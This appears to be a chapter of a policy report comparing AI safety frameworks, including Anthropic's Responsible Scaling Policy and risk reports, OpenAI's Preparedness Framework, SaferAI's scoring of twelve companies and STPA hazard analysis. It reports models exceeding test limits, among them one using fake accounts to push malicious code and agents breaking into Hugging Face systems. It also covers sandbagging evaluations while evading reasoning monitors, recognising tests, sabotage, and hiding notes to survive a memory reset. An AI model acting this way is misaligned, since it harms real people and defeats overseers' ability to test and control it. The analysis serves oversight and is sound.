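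In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate such devices more generally. On the paper's web page, the FDA stresses that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments closed on October 19.

The FDA thinks a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, as MedTech Dive reports. It is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety. It might then run on real cases without clinicians seeing its answers, or go through a clinical study. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten qualities that the tests might cover, including recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty and staying within the device's job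 when a user tries to push it further. The FDA would test the finished product and not the underlying model alone, much as EASA would approve a particular use of a language model.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which prepares applications for device makers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical, because the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. Lenz also points out that the paper doesn't discuss how makers should write the requirements they derive pass marks from. This is a serious gap, because a maker without requirements can't say what a changed model has to preserve.

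The device maker also may not control the model. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a third-party model can affect what a device refuses to answer and how the maker tracks versions. If a lab replaces the model behind a medical assistant, the assistant may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of changes. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which a lab could confidentially describe its model's training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. The FDA recognises that labs have little incentive to take part.

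### Could a lab use a change plan?

A device maker usually retrains a model to do the same job better, whereas a lab trains a new frontier model largely so that it can do things the previous one couldn't. Under rules like the FDA's, almost every major release would therefore need a new application.

The maker of the intensive-care monitor retrains it on more data and then notices that it can also predict instability. The FDA requires a new application because the maker wants to advertise that ability. Basing the requirement on what the maker advertises makes sense for a product that hospitals buy for a stated purpose. But a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model matters even if the lab never mentions it, because users can discover it themselves.

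Labs also make smaller changes, and a plan would suit these much better. Suppose a lab's biology classifier blocks too many students' homework questions. The lab could declare in advance that it will retrain the classifier only to reduce these mistakes, and that each new version must still block at least 99% of a locked set of dangerous requests. It would compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, and would not release a version that failed. The lab would have to add requests to the set as attackers found new wordings, and keep the whole set out of its training data.

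Labs could also adopt the FDA's rules on which changes need a new review. In the skin-lesion example, the maker has to apply again if it gives the results to patients instead of clinicians, even if the analysis stays the same. OpenAI made a comparable change when it launched its "dots" agents on GPT-6 Astra. Under a similar rule, a lab would need a new review before it gave an existing model new tools, let it run unsupervised for longer or offered it to a new group of users. The FDA can reject a plan and punish a maker that departs from it, whereas a lab that wrote its own plan could exempt itself from it.

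A plan approved in advance would be of little use for a new generation of models. It must describe each change and set a test with a pass mark, and a lab can't do either for an ability that nobody has thought of. Capability thresholds partly fill this gap, but they cover only the dangers that someone has already named. A lab could add a broader rule, such as requiring a full review whenever a model's general test scores rise by more than a set amount. Under that rule, most new flagship models would probably get a full review, as new medical devices do.

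## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, like a medical device maker's approved change plan, states in advance what the company will do as its models change. A device maker that departs from its plan breaks the law, whereas Anthropic wrote its own policy and its board can amend it. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, and the changes between them show how far a lab can commit itself before it knows what its models will be able to do.

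### The 2023 design

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, language models did little more than chat, and the company wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Each set of safeguards formed an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the company couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

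Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still based its levels on a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic also hoped to influence other companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic expected that once a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments the evidence and ask them to act. It suspected even then that it could not meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them.

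### What the first year's tests missed

All of this depends on tests that can show which side of a threshold a model is on. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, and the list remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In two of these lapses, which did little harm, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced the test tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better.

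Weak elicitation was more serious. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, so that a test measures what a determined user could get from the model. Some of Anthropic's evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning first, or running it several times and keeping the best answer. For example, a model that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A tester who allows only one attempt will therefore probably miss an ability that an attacker could use by trying repeatedly and recognising a good answer.

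The policy also called for a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, because a model that was below a threshold at one test could improve enough to cross it before the next. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict the margin with any confidence. It relied on rough estimates and judged the risk minimal.

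Version 2.0, published with the list, changed the rules accordingly. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests. It also replaced the sixfold buffer and the preset tests with a case, made by Anthropic, that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic was now relying on its own judgement instead of a number. When aviation gave up an untestable numerical target for software, it adopted the detailed objectives of DO-178C instead.

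### Stronger protections in 2025

The original scheme led to stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models, with classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy made it develop these classifiers.

The thresholds were less useful for showing when risk had become high. By Anthropic's account, its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. It added the safeguards as a precaution, but found that it had a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same while it was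 uncertain about the risk itself.

Also in May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against them to meet it. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards on a public model, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference.

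Anthropic had more trouble with a threshold for AI research, which covered models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

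Anthropic had already practised writing a risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. The company published the pilot with an internal review and one by the evaluation group METR.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise that, regardless of what other companies did, it would hold back a model until safeguards made the risk acceptable.

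Anthropic made the change partly because of the uncertainty about thresholds and partly because the US government had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

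In the new version, Anthropic also argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. If three companies sell models that would help an attacker equally and one withdraws its model, the attacker will use another, so the withdrawal achieves little. If a careful company pauses, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

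The argument has some merit, but each of the three companies can make it. All three would then continue, although everyone would be safer if they all stopped. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and wants governments to solve it. Certified industries do not let a maker use this argument. An aircraft company can't excuse a dangerous fault by saying that passengers would otherwise fly on a competitor's equally dangerous aircraft.

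### How version 3.4 works

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still lists this version as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy starts from four capability thresholds and presents the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
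|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, which would probably require much stronger security |
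| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of alignment and safeguards | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the company's own chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

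Anthropic plans to take the measures in the middle column whatever its competitors do. It does not commit to meeting the right-hand column if acting alone, though it expects to do so for known weapons and for misaligned models.

The "strong argument" replaces the preset lists of controls. An earlier version of the policy drew on safety cases, the structured arguments used in other industries, and this version goes further in that direction. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, but for now it judges its own.

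The threshold for automated research has the most exact definition. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

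Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. It must describe each threat, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from the previous report's description.

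The company's own experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They send the report and their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy.

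A decision to go ahead may depend heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. In that case, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it.

For models that cross the automated research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic doesn't have enough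 information to tell, which it expects will often be the case. It can pause in other circumstances, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Outside review is mandatory only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold, and its public version omits so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report.

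Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must know the subject well and have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

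### One threat in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models in use on July 15. Among other threats, it examines sabotage by misaligned models, particularly those working inside Anthropic. Such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

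Anthropic claims that the risk of catastrophic harm is low and supports this with an eight-part argument. It first argues that the models probably can't do much in secret. It then argues that the faults it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Four kinds of evidence support this last point: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how the company trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and only the combination supports "very unlikely". If the four were independent and each halved the odds, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. The reduction would be smaller if a single cause could make several of them look reassuring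 at once, as darkness could mislead all three of GE's runway cameras.

Anthropic's safeguards include monitoring programs that search records of what models have done for signs of trouble. Other controls, including isolated computing environments, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes, can stop an action before it does damage. The company thinks these measures are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. For hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, it claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to succeed. Confidence that a model is safe therefore depends heavily on evidence that this worst form of misalignment is absent.

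The remaining parts cover misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, and whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The latter serves the same purpose as GE's list of failure conditions and is equally hard to prove complete.

Anthropic rates the remaining risk as "low", as it later did for Mythos 5.1, but gives no probability, so an inspector could not find that the risk exceeds that rating. In aviation, an inspector can find that a design fails to meet "extremely remote" because the term has a number attached.

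Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review this part of the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and found the text candid and largely faithful. The review also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published, including that one passage was more reassuring than the full record. This is a quick way to check a report for omissions against a company's files, but it is weak evidence of safety, since a model that was hiding something would have a reason to approve the report.

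The contractor chats in The Next Web's title are an example of what the reporting rules can reveal. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its biological safeguards in the August report. A company that published only test scores for new models would have had no obvious place to mention it.

### When a model recognises a test

In the August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It also warns in the policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

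A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, shows why this is hard to resolve. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that public versions have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

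Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have made the models safer, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. If a newer model's true rate of misconduct were still 21%, it would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of completing all 43 runs without leaving the exercise. If it did complete them all, the testers could be confident that something had changed, but not that the model would behave as well on a real company's network, where nothing suggested a test.

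This undermines the 3/*n* bound. If a model behaves well in 1,000 scenarios but recognises 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every scenario as a test, there is no bound, however many the testers run. Testers don't know which scenarios the model has recognised, and those with the strongest incentives to misbehave may also look the most artificial.

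Tests of ability have a related problem, because a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly, which would look the same as a lack of ability or poor elicitation. Test recognition could therefore weaken both the August argument's claim that models can't do much in secret and its evidence from their behaviour at once. Anthropic plans to supplement its tests with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which doesn't rely only on the model's behaviour.

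### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's risk reports before the policy required outside review. METR studied the section on automated research in the first report, from February 2026, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objects to the survey's sample size and the wording and framing of its questions, and considers the results little evidence about the overall risk.

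Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for the expected changes. In the updated review, METR still found the support inadequate. The policy did not make the company's decisions depend on satisfying METR.

For the August report, METR reviewed two sections under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly light review based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A mandatory review would give outside reviewers more freedom, because the policy lets them publish anything except confidential information.

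METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. But in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

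In a wider study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A threshold of two falls well inside that range, so the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The rewritten policy dropped the old safety levels, but it is still difficult to know when a model or a company has reached a threshold.

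Readers can't check the estimate themselves either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and it would be a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Aircraft makers also keep engineering data from the public, but the FAA can see the data and refuse a certificate.

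On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as past acceleration.

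The rule on outside review has a gap. It applies when Anthropic concludes that a *model* crosses the threshold, but the company has concluded that its overall progress meets the threshold and has not concluded that any released model does. If the next risk report, due by February 2027, covers only models like Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't yet apply. The plans for the threshold promise outside review of progress on the company's safeguards, and the Trust can ask for a full review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust didn't ask for one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

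### Did the rules change when they began to bind?

The timing of the rewrite is the best evidence for critics who think Anthropic withdrew its commitments when they became inconvenient. The company dropped the old promise two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out the AI research threshold. It had earlier narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied it. In July 2026, it revised the definition of the automated research threshold one week before the August report's assessment date. The new definition excludes cases where AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same.

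There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that its models had crossed the threshold, and has since announced that it meets the narrower version of the automated research threshold. Some amendments have made the policy stricter, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers. The company also argues, fairly, that the old rules sometimes distorted its work, as when a three-month deadline led to rushed tests.

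*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, cautiously supports Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. GovAI considers honesty about constraints better than promises that a company won't keep, and it values the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems a reasonable view of the rewrite as communication, but the new policy is a weaker constraint because a company can satisfy most of it by explaining its decision.

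The public roadmap that accompanies the policy is similarly limited, because Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress but doesn't treat the goals as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal early, in October 2026. It built an automated system to search for ways past its biological safeguards and compared the results with what outsiders found in its bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. This work is useful and had a clear test of success, but missing the goal would not have stopped a release.

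On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) explains the company's recent steps. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he thinks developers need to slow down, and he proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit the pace of development.

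The pause shows that a company can act alone at some commercial cost, which the argument about competition might have led people to doubt. But it covers only general release, so development can continue inside the company, where the risks of sabotage and automated research are greatest. Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time, but two days after the announcement the policy was still version 3.4, which doesn't require Anthropic to maintain the pause.

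An aircraft maker has much less freedom than Anthropic to change the rules it follows, because the rules in force when it submits its application form most of its certification basis. If a rule doesn't suit a new technology, the maker can propose another way to comply, as Collins did for its cruise adviser, but the FAA has to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

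A lab could copy part of this arrangement without waiting for a law. It could assess each model under the version of its policy in force when training began, and let an outside body veto any exception. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its main procedures, so they would find no breach if the board had changed a procedure first.

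## Twelve AI companies' safety frameworks measured against high-risk industries

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic and other AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%.

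### How the companies scored

The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. The first, risk identification, covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that the risk is too high. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

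One researcher gave the initial scores for governance and another gave them for the other three areas. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores. A bare mention of a practice earned 10%, and a reasonable description with important gaps earned 50%. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

| Area | Median of the twelve | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
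|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copies its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median. Among the real companies, OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

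The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that. Scores for their plans to protect model weights varied most, from zero to 74% for Amazon, which names the encryption standards it uses.

Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they accept. The median score for measures against a model escaping human control was 6%.

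### Missing practice or missing disclosure

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that does more than it publishes gets a low score. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance partly reflects this. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that review decisions, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The score fell, though the councils may still exist. xAI got zero for protecting its model weights because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", without listing any.

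Other low scores probably reflect work that nobody has done. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still researching what to do about models at its highest level of misalignment risk. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, and the current one has no equivalent. OpenAI also recorded in its change log that it was giving safety drills a lower priority than having testers continuously attack its safeguards. No company stated the probability of severe harm it would accept. In its later risk reports, Anthropic still rates risks as "low" or "very low", which suggests it had no number to disclose.

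A good score can also be misleading, because a company may not follow its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the tests. The ranking also depends on which material the assessors consider. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this assessment, but the AI Lab Watch project, which also counts safety research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

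Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. Two other companies changed their frameworks during the study, and the researchers found both less specific afterwards. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but now refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Anthropic published long explanations for its changes, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified theirs.

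### OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same if-then design as Anthropic's original policy. So does version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that could undermine human control |
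| Thresholds | Two for each risk, High and Critical | Usually one for each risk |
| Protections | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A recommended level of security for the weights, and safeguards that the company may choose from a list |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Grounds for relaxing the rules | A rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards | The model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose |

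OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. The risk must have a plausible route to harm, and testers must be able to measure the model ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that fail a condition, such as a model's ability to do badly in tests on purpose, may go on a separate list for research. The measurement condition is awkward because it leaves some of the least understood dangers with the lightest obligations.

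In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. For AI research, one sign of the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace.

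OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed. Google DeepMind compares a model with other "widely available" models, so as those improve, a new model has to be more capable to count as dangerous.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's capacity to do this work is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

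OpenAI can relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this last condition with very weak ones. Google DeepMind also lets itself count only the risk it adds, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had not specified a method for weighing safety against innovation.

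In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws. The new framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older framework. OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The first Critical model

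OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies no safeguards for models at its top risk level. For each risk, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards. Until 2026, nobody had seen what OpenAI would do with a model at that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks to secure its research computers. On August 7, it concluded that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls again and kept its largest training run on hold, but continued some smaller-scale work on Astra. It restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra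 was a Critical model and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still planning the revision. So, within about a month and with Astra already built, it worked out the requirements for a Critical model and judged that Astra met them. An aircraft maker has to agree on the standard with the FAA first, partly because a company that writes the standard after building the product can fit it to the product. OpenAI did delay its own research, though, and add monitoring that increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

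The evidence was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a test set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, leaving about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, which monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected.

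OpenAI gave these figures without a pass mark, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already criticized the sections on safeguards because they mostly don't state a level of assurance. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

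### Looking for hazards systematically

The Hugging Face break-in came out of a test, and labs rely on testing to discover dangers. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Hazard analysis is meant to find gaps like this before they lead to an accident.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) points out that AI companies identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and experts' forecasts, but do not describe a systematic method. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic method that engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. Older methods mostly cover the ways each part of a system could fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but a person or program gives the wrong command or fails to give the right one.

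The analysis has four stages:

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard round to make a constraint, so "the agent sends secret code outside the company" becomes "the agent must not send secret code outside the company".
2. They draw a map of everyone and everything that gives commands, what each command controls, and what information comes back.
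3. They take each command and ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gave it, if someone gave it in the wrong circumstances, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. For each dangerous case, they work out what could bring it about.

Mylius tried this on an imaginary AI company whose research agent might leak secret code. In one dangerous case, staff shut the agent down too late. In another, a memory reset failed to clear everything. In a third, the agent saved notes in ordinary project files, where they survived the reset. A group asked to think of ways an AI could steal code might well focus on the theft and overlook how long a shutdown takes.

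Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, but doesn't show how many a good workshop would miss. The analysis also started with 18 hazards from an existing threat model, so STPA would help a lab more with tracing the causes of known dangers than with discovering new kinds, where the twelve companies scored close to zero.

OpenAI's later safeguards resemble the requirements that such an analysis produces. In August, the company redesigned its research network so that no single compromised program can give a model unauthorised internet access. Airliners must meet a similar requirement that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. In November, OpenAI announced that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

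STPA would also examine the steps before the order. Under the August arrangements, an alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If those times still applied, a 35-second stop could come an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop that removes the human delay when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

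### An illustrative example: a coding agent and a live database

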